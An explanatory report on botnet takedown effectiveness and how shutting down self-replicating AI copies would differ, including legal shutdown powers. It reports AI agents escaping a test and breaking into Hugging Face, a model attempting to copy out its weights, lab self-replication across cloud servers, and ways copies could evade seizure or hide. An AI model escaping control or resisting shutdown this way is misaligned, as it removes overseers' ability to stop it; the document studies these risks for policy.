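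Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend and then matched those periods to events in the news, so some matches could be coincidences. The differences between countries are better evidence that police action caused the falls. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but rose by 146% in the Netherlands. The researchers believe this was revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

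In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) independently studied the December 2018 operation using traffic from an internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter soon returned under a new domain name.

Neither study had a comparison group unaffected by the takedowns. The closest substitute comes from a police advertising campaign. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid for Google adverts, shown only in the UK, warning people who searched for booters that attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. The contrast is fairly persuasive because the two countries' booter users share a language and many forums. A domain seizure doesn't allow this comparison because it affects customers everywhere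 at once.

### Two waves of seizures in 2022 and 2023

In December 2022, police in several countries tried again on a larger scale. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of them had helped the police with the operation by monitoring and ranking booters beforehand. This collaboration gave them unusually good data, including records of everyone who visited the seized domains.

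The first wave took down 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five returned, half of them within 19 hours, and 23 never did. In the second wave, in May 2023, the police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours. The operators had also begun to rely less on American companies. The share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second, though the second figure is based on only 13 domains.

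Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% after the first wave and recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect. The first result is uncertain. In one honeypot dataset, the estimated fall is about 39%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 62%. Attacks also often fall around Christmas, as they did in two of the four datasets in December 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on the takedown's effect.

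Booters that returned on new domains got 80–90% less traffic than they had on their old ones, even though most of the domain names were similar. Attacks recovered anyway, probably because customers had other options. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves, and smaller new ones appeared.

The seizures seem to have done lasting damage to particular sellers without much reducing demand for attacks. Cutting off payments may have a similar effect. When PayPal closed booters' accounts, only 11% of the customers who had paid the vDOS booter through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. But vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

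### Attack traffic after March 2026

Early figures for the operation of 19 March 2026 against Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad come from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. It counts attacks of more than one terabit per second, which are among the largest ever recorded. Cloudflare (2026) reports blocking about 130 of them from January to March and 805 from April to June, the first full quarter after the operation. The number fell to 251 from July to September, a drop that Cloudflare (2026) describes as "possibly a reflection" of the March action.

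That explanation would hold only if the operation took more than three months to show its effect. Even after the fall, there were nearly twice as many of these attacks as in the first quarter. Smaller attacks also became much more common. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million attacks on networks in the third quarter, about three times as many as a year earlier, and 98% of them were below one gigabit per second. New botnets such as Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot had appeared by then.

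A comparison with 2025 would be more useful, because Aisuru was at its strongest then. In the third quarter of that year, Cloudflare counted an average of 14 "hyper-volumetric" attacks a day, or about 1,300 over the quarter. But that category can include attacks that send an extremely high number of data packets without reaching one terabit per second, so the fall from 1,300 to 251 may be partly due to a difference in what Cloudflare counted.

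Other events make the 2026 figures harder to interpret. A 21-country police operation against booters took down 53 domains in spring 2026, and Cloudflare suggests the operation may explain why traffic fell after peaking in April. War in Iran, the football World Cup and a NATO summit also influenced who attacked whom.

Figures from elsewhere are mixed. The security company Link11 recorded 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026, but the intensity of attacks reached new records, according to *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026). In Russia, the March operation brought no improvement, according to *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (CNews, 2026). Companies that sell protection mostly see attacks on their own customers, so their figures can differ and still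 all be accurate.

### Conficker six years after containment

Attack figures don't show what happens to infected machines after a botnet's operators lose control of them. The best long-term evidence on this comes from the Conficker worm, which an industry group contained in early 2009 by registering or blocking the domain names it used. On two occasions that March, the operators used small mistakes by the group to update part of the botnet. The group otherwise mostly kept them out, and the operators later abandoned the botnet.

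*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole's records to track Conficker in 62 countries until September 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected after almost six years. Conficker kept growing after its containment, typically peaking in late 2010, because each infected machine searched for others to infect without needing instructions.

To avoid counting the same machine repeatedly, the researchers counted the addresses seen in an average hour rather than in a week. A German internet provider typically gave a customer a new address every day, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months, so a weekly count would have made Germany look much worse. The hourly count missed machines that were switched off, but it allowed a fair comparison of how quickly the numbers fell.

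After the peak, infections in each country fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. If *H* is the number at the peak and *t* is the number of weeks since then, the number still infected in the median country was about:

infected(*t*) = *H* × e^(−0.009*t*)

Conficker declined by 37% a year. At that rate, a botnet halves in about 18 months and takes nearly five years to shrink by 90%. Kelihos declined much faster, with sinkhole counts falling by about 85% in less than eight months. Conficker was unusually hard to remove because it disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, so other botnets probably decline faster than it did.

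Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help internet providers notify customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in these countries. The p-value was 0.54, so a difference at least this large would be common even if the centres had no effect. Only a handful of countries had such centres, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. Staff in Germany also said much of the country's response to Conficker came before its centre opened.

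A machine that could catch Conficker was often vulnerable to other malware. About 15% of the addresses that contacted the GameOver Zeus sinkhole in late 2014 also appeared in the Conficker records. Some of this overlap came from different machines sharing an address, but a stricter day-by-day comparison still found a 6% overlap. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because its operators no longer controlled it, which would have been a mistake given the risk of other infections.

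### What survived in Emotet, LockBit and Lumma

Malware code is easy to copy, so it usually survives a takedown. The United States disrupted the Moobot botnet under a court order in 2024. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) describes how, more than two years later, a researcher found an exposed server containing Moobot's source code and records of active attacks. A network's recovery depends more on whether it still has operators, customers and infected machines than on its code.

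The January 2021 takedown of Emotet kept the botnet out of action for almost ten months, far longer than the effects of the booter seizures lasted. Police in several countries took over its servers, and in April a file they had distributed removed Emotet from the machines still infected. But Emotet's code and some of its operators remained, and in mid-November researchers saw a new version arriving on computers already infected with TrickBot. Emotet could restart on this other gang's machines because TrickBot had survived the action against it in 2020. By March 2022, Black Lotus Labs had counted about 130,000 infected machines in the new botnet. US authorities had estimated the old one at more than 1.6 million over about ten months. The counts used different methods, but the new botnet was probably much smaller.

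LockBit was a ransomware service. Its core group supplied the software and websites to "affiliates", who broke into victims' networks and shared the ransoms. In February 2024 the NCA and its partners took over LockBit's systems in Operation Cronos. The group opened a new website within a week, so the operation achieved very little if measured by how long LockBit was offline. But the NCA also obtained information about the affiliates and showed that LockBit had kept victims' data after they paid, despite promising to delete it. In May the NCA publicly named the group's alleged leader, a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev.

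The NCA reported at that time that LockBit's active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69, and its average monthly attacks in the UK by 73%. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis later estimated that ransom payments to LockBit were about 79% lower in the second half of 2024 than in the first. LockBit kept its code, its alleged leader and some affiliates, and released a new version of its software in September 2025. It had lost many customers, who could no longer trust it to keep their identities secret.

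Lumma, which steals passwords, recovered faster. On 21 May 2025 Microsoft and authorities in several countries acted against about 2,300 of its domains. Microsoft had found more than 394,000 Windows computers infected with Lumma in the previous two months. The security company Trend Micro reported that by July Lumma was targeting almost as many accounts as before. Its developers were still free, and its customers evidently returned. Lumma probably depended less than a botnet does on keeping its infected machines, because the passwords it had already copied could still be used to make money.

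Lumma's business suffered again that autumn, after someone published what were said to be its core members' personal details. Trend Micro saw customers move to rival programs, including StealC, which police targeted the following year. The security company Bitdefender reported large new Lumma campaigns in early 2026.

### Disruption, arrests and trust

Critics argue that takedowns without arrests disrupt crime for only weeks. In the booter case, a 30% drop in attacks for six weeks would prevent about as many attacks as normally occur in 1.8 weeks. Two such operations a year would prevent about 7% of the annual total if the second worked as well as the first, but the second wave of booter seizures apparently did not. Emotet and Lumma also support the critics, because people who knew how to rebuild the networks were still free to do so.

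But the booter studies don't show that adding arrests makes the effect last much longer. Police arrested operators in both December 2018 and December 2022, and attacks still recovered within a few months. Collier and colleagues also found no consistent effect from widely reported court cases. Arrests seem more useful when a network depends on one person. Pyotr Levashov's arrest in 2017 probably helped keep Kelihos from recovering again, though the FBI's technical methods may also have contributed.

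Defenders of repeated disruption argue that it makes crime more expensive and leaves criminals unsure whom to trust. LockBit's loss of affiliates is the best evidence for this, though much of that evidence comes from the agency that led the operation. Some booter operators also left the market, including two who advertised their domains and source code for sale. Hack Forums users discussed the risk of arrest more seriously than they had five years earlier, when many had dismissed the British police as incompetent. The number of relevant posts was small.

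The NCA also tried to create distrust directly by setting up fake booters. *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the Cambridge research, argues that customers may be deterred if they suspect the next site belongs to the police. But the fake sites received only about 7,000 visits in two months, and attacks returned to their earlier level. Distrust may therefore have led some customers to switch sellers rather than give up.

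The longest-lasting effect in the 2019 study followed the closure of the booter section on Hack Forums, which made it harder for sellers and customers to find each other. The forum's owner closed the section after a phone call from an FBI agent, without any police seizure. But Israeli police had arrested the alleged operators of vDOS seven weeks earlier, so the closure may not explain the whole effect.

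The Emotet, LockBit and Lumma takedowns have no comparison group. Ransom payments fell across the industry in 2024, partly because LockBit's rival BlackCat shut down that March, so LockBit might have earned less even without Operation Cronos. Police could seize booter sites in random order over several months and compare those seized early with those still running. But customers would probably move from the seized sites to the running ones, which would make the seizures look more effective than they were. Researchers would still need to measure total attacks to find out whether customers had stopped or just moved.

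## How AI running on distributed compute differs from a botnet

Emotet and Lumma needed people to rebuild them after their takedowns. An AI system that could copy itself onto new computers might do some of that rebuilding without people. The evidence on such systems comes from laboratory experiments and one real break-in by AI agents, and anything beyond that is conjecture.

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to plan steps towards a goal, carries them out and adjusts to the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into three parts: the language model, a "harness" that turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results, and a "scaffold" that gives the model tools such as a memory. The model is a file of learned numbers called weights. The parts can be in different places. For example, the harness might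 run on a laptop in Lyon and the model in a data centre in Virginia. Who can stop the agent depends mostly on where the weights are and who controls the hardware there.

| Target | Who can stop it directly | Effect of seizing one server or domain |
|---|---|---|
| An agent calling a developer's service | The developer, by closing the account or withdrawing the model | Seizing the customer's server stops the agents run from it; redirecting the service's domain would also cut off other customers |
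| A model on rented cloud servers | The cloud company, by ending the rental | Stops the copy on that server, but not copies elsewhere |
| A model on hijacked machines | Each machine's owner or hosting company | Stops the copy on that machine, but not copies elsewhere |
| A model in a protected data centre | The owner, or the government of that country | Might block access from outside, but the model keeps running |

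### An agent that depends on a developer

An agent that calls a developer's service is the closest of these to a botnet with a central server. The harness sends each request to the developer and needs the model's reply to determine the next step. The developer can therefore stop every agent that uses the model, whatever country the harness is in.

In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July. A single company had cut off users around the world without any foreign court or police force having to act, but a great many of those users had done nothing wrong.

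An operator who loses access to a model can connect the harness to another developer's model or to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. To cut off access, the developer also has to know that the agent is using its model, which is not always obvious.

In July 2026 AI agents broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had detected the intrusion and responded to it (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It did not yet know which model drove the agents, or whether the attackers were using a hosted service or running an open-weight model themselves, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

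The agents were OpenAI's own and had escaped from an environment where the company was testing its models' hacking abilities. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 or 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach affected it. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found in an internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI then realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident, as Willison explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. It publicly admitted responsibility the next day. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* confirms that two of its models were involved, mainly one that it used only internally.

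Hugging Face could defend its own systems without knowing who was attacking them, but it would have needed OpenAI's help to stop the agents themselves. Neither company knew this for several days. A court willing to order a shutdown on 16 July would not have known which company should receive the order.

### Why a sinkhole would not disable a copy

A model can run on a rented server without its developer's involvement. Someone rents a machine with suitable processors, loads the weights and starts the harness. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that copies set up this way needed nothing from the original once the files had arrived.

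The main technical difference from a botnet is that a copy of an AI model can work out its next step by itself once it has its instructions. A machine infected with Kelihos waited for jobs, so it had little to do after the FBI redirected it to a sinkhole. If defenders redirected the domain through which an AI copy received messages, the copy would stop receiving them but could carry on with its task.

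The difference is not absolute. Conficker kept spreading without its operators, and EggJagger can presumably keep stealing without new orders. But these programs can only follow the instructions in their code. Conficker could not devise a new way to spread when computer owners fixed the flaws it used, but a capable model might.

Copies of a model may still depend on one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that stopping one instance stops the wider activity only if the others depend on it or someone can interrupt them too. Several copies might divide their work through a shared server, or pay for computing from a single cryptocurrency wallet. Seizing either could damage the whole operation while leaving every copy running. Disconnecting a server from the internet would also leave the model running, but it could no longer affect anything outside the building. *AI Loss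 of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) therefore recommends targeting what an uncontrolled AI needs to keep operating, including data centres, networks and electricity.

Rented servers give investigators a good place to start, because the cloud company controls the hardware and has a record of who pays for it. Air and colleagues put the price of renting one older AI processor, enough for a small but capable model, at $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, one copy would cost about $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month, and a thousand copies roughly $0.7 million to $1.4 million. Somebody has to earn or steal that money and get it to a cloud company. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest strict identity checks on cloud customers as one way to stop an AI system from acquiring more hardware. These checks would do little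 at a bulletproof host, but few such hosts are likely to have many AI processors.

### How much memory a model needs

A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, the learned numbers in its weights. To run at a practical speed, the model generally has to fit into the fast memory attached to the processors. The memory for the weights alone is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

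A model with 27 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), needs 54 gigabytes (GB) of memory to hold them. Storing each parameter less precisely saves memory but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Hardware that could hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 4 | 13.5 GB | One high-end gaming card |
| 27 billion | 16 | 54 GB | One AI processor with 80 GB |
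| 122 billion | 8 | 122 GB | Two AI processors with 80 GB each |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB, or 1 terabyte (TB) | One large AI server |

These are minimum figures, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on. The last row is realistic for the strongest models that anyone can download. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 TB. Thirteen 80 GB processors could hold that much, as could a single server with eight newer processors.

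A home router usually has less than 1 GB of memory, so it could not hold even the smallest model in the table. In principle, a model could be split across many routers. If each had 100 MB to spare, the 54 GB model would need 540 of them. If each router passed its result to the next and every transfer took 20 milliseconds, the transfers alone would take almost 11 seconds for each word or part of a word, and the routers' slow processors would add to that. A botnet like Anyproxy would therefore be nearly useless for running a large model, but it could help hide one running on a single good server by relaying the server's traffic, as it did for Anyproxy's customers.

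### How many sites, and how visible

Large AI models' hardware requirements make them easier to shut down. A botnet can use almost any device with an internet connection, but a large model needs expensive and comparatively rare equipment. Barnett reports that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Satellite images, electricity use and sales records can help governments find these data centres. Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down an uncontrolled system would be fairly straightforward technically if it stayed inside data centres.

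But running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a leading model might need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. Even a small untracked share of the world's processors could therefore run many copies of a model. Suppose there were 10 million AI processors, each with 80 GB of memory, and governments could monitor 99% of them. The other 100,000 could still run about 7,700 copies of a 1 TB model, at 13 processors each.

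A data centre is also easier to find than a rogue copy of an AI model running inside it. The data centre may contain thousands of servers running AI models for legitimate customers, and the rogue copy would look much like the rest. The operator might have to examine what each customer was doing, or cut off many customers to be sure of stopping the copy.

The advantage may shrink as small models improve. Air and colleagues note that two of the models they tested could fit on high-end consumer hardware. If a dangerous model could run on gaming computers, the number of possible hosts would be closer to that of a botnet. Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking down copies on personal computers might be impossible in practice.

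A 1 TB file of model weights fits on an ordinary disk, so someone can keep it without owning any AI processors and start a new copy later. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI system might itself leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when the authorities relaxed their controls. Seizing processors limits how many copies can run, but the authorities still can't be sure that nobody has kept the file.

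### The replication experiment of May 2026

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether a model could take over another machine and install a working copy of a model there. They owned or rented all the machines and had deliberately made the targets insecure. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model carrying out the task | Successes, excluding refusals | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all attempts |
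|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

The two Qwen models are open-weight, so they could copy themselves. The Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% therefore measures its skill at installing another, probably weaker, model. The improvement within each family is still striking, since the newer versions came out less than a year after the older ones.

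In a separate test, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India from three cloud companies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine and gave it one instruction. It installed a copy of itself on the American machine, that copy installed another in Finland, and the Finnish copy installed one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

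If police had seized the Canadian server at that moment, the copies on the other machines could have continued. A botnet of four machines would have been easier to clean up, because malware installed by the same program is usually identical, so one removal command can work on every machine. Air and colleagues found that their agents set up copies with different folders and start-up files, so a single removal program might miss some. The three cloud companies could have switched off all four machines, but only if they had known which customers to look at.

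The controlled setting made the task much easier than it would be elsewhere. Each target had one simple weakness and none of the defences that companies normally use. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack and made sure it had enough memory and disk space. They didn't test finding suitable machines on the open internet, which they think would probably be the main obstacle. Few publicly reachable servers have the right processors, and owners of such expensive equipment have more reason than the owner of an old router to notice a stranger using it.

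A copy can make up for a low success rate by trying more targets. With a 33% chance of success, it needs about three suitable targets on average to produce one more copy. In another series of tests, the larger Qwen model's rate fell to 6% on the third machine, and at that rate a copy would need about 17 targets. The researchers can supply those machines in a laboratory, but outside it the copies might run out of suitable targets.

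### METR's threat model and later evidence

The idea that an AI system might survive by copying itself predates these experiments. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation" that covered agents that can "acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to novel challenges". The definition did not require a model to steal its own weights from its developer, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). In November 2024 METR published its "rogue replication threat model", which treats agents that gain resources and evade shutdown as a danger in their own right.

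When METR published this, researchers had mostly tested parts of the process separately. In 2025, the RepliBench tests covered four parts: obtaining resources, copying out weights, installing a model on new hardware and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but never had to complete the whole sequence. Other researchers gave an open-weight model direct access to the target machine, and it copied itself in 70% of attempts. The 2026 experiment combined breaking in with copying, which fills a gap in the evidence for METR's scenario. It did not test whether the copies could earn money or survive attempts to remove them.

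The evidence that a model would try this on its own is weaker. Air and colleagues instructed their agents to replicate. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which they cite, reported that success in its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it saw no spontaneous attempts. In another study, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents about being retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it did so in 0.5% of trials. Models can evidently behave this way under particular conditions, but this doesn't establish a lasting drive to spread.

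A criminal could supply the motive by giving a model the same instruction the researchers gave. Police might then have a suspect to arrest, but the arrest would not stop copies of the model already running.

AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic no longer includes it among the abilities that trigger one of its higher levels of safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a category for further research. These changes are weak evidence that the danger has fallen, since models became much better at replicating themselves over the same period.

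Writers also disagree about whether a shutdown could work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the strongest position, that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI system can replicate reliably. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because shutting down a server still removes a copy, and the number of copies grows only if new ones appear faster than people remove old ones.

Air and colleagues found that one replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intruder. If every copy of an AI made another each hour, one copy would become nearly 17 million in a day, but the AI would almost certainly run out of usable machines long before then. A larger operation would also be easier to notice, because it would use more processors, money and network traffic. A few copies that kept their activity low could be much harder to find,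 but they could also do less.

### A model in a protected data centre

A model doesn't need to copy itself to survive if the owner of its data centre wants to keep it running. The owner could switch it off at any time, and the data centre's host government could probably force the owner to. Foreign police would be in the same position as the FBI was with Integrity Technology Group in Beijing.

A model running in a large data centre is likely to be the easiest target to find but the hardest for another country to stop. Seizing a domain name might cut off the model's customers abroad, but it would not affect staff with access from inside the data centre or agents already working there. Taking physical control of one server would achieve little, because a large data centre can move the work to another.

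Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that if one state seeks dominance through AI, its rivals will threaten sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. They consider sabotage relatively easy and argue that the threat of it already discourages states from seeking such dominance.

Their argument works best while a project is still training a powerful model, because training requires a large site that is hard to move. Once the model is trained, its owner can store copies of the weights in several places and run it on much less hardware. An attack on the main site might then destroy billions of dollars' worth of equipment without removing the model, and could start a war. If the owner refuses to switch the model off, only the government of the country where the data centre stands can act without risking war, and only if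 its law allows it.

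## National powers to order an AI system or data centre shut down

A government needs legal authority to shut down an AI system, even one running on hardware in its territory. American police could use some of the powers they use against botnets, but only if someone has committed a crime, and an AI system could be dangerous even when no one has. Lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom have therefore proposed special shutdown powers, and the European Union already has a limited one.

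### Hacked machines and rented servers

Suppose copies of an AI model are running on servers around the United States, and the FBI wants to remove them. The model hacked some of the servers, and somebody rented the others with a stolen credit card.

The remote-access warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) suits the hacked servers, because they count as "damaged" whether a person or a model broke into them. The rule also requires the computers to be in at least five districts, which could be an obstacle because relatively few machines can run a large model. If the copies were in only three districts, agents would need an ordinary warrant in each, which is manageable.

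The rented servers are not damaged, because the cloud company agreed to let its customer install software on them. Paying with a stolen card is fraud, but it doesn't impair the company's computers. The FBI would need an ordinary warrant for the data centre, based on the fraud or another crime. The warrant would also have to let agents remove the server, since copying its disk would leave the model running.

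The cloud company could probably act sooner, because its terms of service normally let it close an account for fraud or abuse without going to court. Hosting companies took down about 85% of the Avalanche servers after abuse complaints. But these terms don't require the company to act. If it refuses, and its customer has paid honestly and broken no law, the police have no crime to name in a warrant application.

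### Whose crime it is

A remote-access warrant must be part of an investigation into computer damage under 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5). Every version of that offence requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. A criminal who tells a model to break into servers and copy itself has committed the crime, using the model as a tool. It is unclear who the offender is if nobody gave that instruction. American law does not treat a model as a person who can commit a crime. The developer may have been careless, but even the least demanding version requires intentional access to a computer without permission.

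The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test of their hacking abilities. In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, argues that by most accounts the system did what it was directed to do. A prosecutor could use this to argue that OpenAI intended the hacking. OpenAI could reply that it never intended its agents to attack a real company.

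Investigators might still get a warrant early on, because they only have to show that a crime is likely, not who committed it, but the legal basis can weaken as they learn more. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it looked much like any other hack. A warrant application would have been harder to justify a few days later, after OpenAI had explained that the agents had escaped from a test.

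Governments have not settled who is criminally responsible when an autonomous AI system causes harm. A European Parliament research briefing from September 2026 notes that autonomous AI raises questions about criminal responsibility, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). An American executive order from June directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, which presupposes a human culprit. In Italy, by contrast, failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI systems has carried criminal penalties since 30 September. Such a law gives prosecutors a human or corporate suspect even when nobody intended the system to cause harm.

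### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The closest real case to a government shutdown involved export controls rather than a crime. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use, but with filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not single out the foreign nationals the directive barred. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

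The government cited a way to bypass the filters but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It never published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic trained a new filter to stop the bypass before Fable 5 returned worldwide.

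The case shows that an order to one company can have wide effects, but it is a weak precedent for a shutdown because export controls restrict who can receive a technology, not whether it runs. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans would have kept their access. The order also worked because the company obeyed it and controlled the servers or accounts through which people used the models, so it would not have stopped anyone from running a stolen copy.

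### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a dedicated shutdown power. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It would apply to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A covered company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off particular users, or shut it down completely. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within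 15 days.

A covered incident is any of the following, if it happens outside structured testing:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
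- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that such an incident has occurred, the Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the company would carry out the order and the department would get no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, the total would reach $500 million in 25 days, equal to the revenue threshold that brings a company under the bill.

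Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the Anthropic case and the Hugging Face break-in, but the text may not cover either. The bypass of Fable 5's filters does not clearly match any of the four kinds of incident. The break-in began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes. The revenue test is another problem because, read literally, it depends on what a particular system earned in the previous calendar year, and a new model earned nothing. The department could perhaps correct this in its required annual update of the definitions.

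The bill is also poorly suited to a copy of a model that has escaped its developer's control. The developer cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's server, and a thief running it is unlikely to earn $500 million by selling access. A cloud company that only rents out the server would probably not be covered either.

The bill mentions foreign countries only once, when it allows investigations outside the United States "consistent with applicable law". But it does not limit shutdown orders to American servers, so the department could presumably order an American company to stop a model it runs in Ireland.

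On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse.

### British data centres

In spring 2026 the British Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. Eleven MPs supported the amendment but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The campaign group ControlAI also backed it. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, argued that Britain is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on a threat on its own soil.

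UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow a shutdown if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had contributed to this, and that the result was a "catastrophic risk". Data centres would need equipment to carry out a shutdown and secure communications with the government, and they would have to hold regular emergency exercises. If an operator broke these rules, officials could close its premises or turn off its systems themselves.

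The amendment covers only AI systems that are available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so it might not cover a stolen model running secretly in a British data centre. Miotti said the power would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain, but a model still in development might not be available to anyone outside the company.

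The Commons discussed the amendment on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and UK Parliament lists a House of Lords version of the bill dated the next day. The Commons evidently did not adopt the new power, because the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed one in the Lords in September. He argued that Britain has "no specific agile statutory mechanism" to force a shutdown, according to TechRadar's *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'*. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records that Part 4 of the bill would let ministers issue directions for national security, but it could be disputed whether a general power to give directions includes ordering a shutdown.

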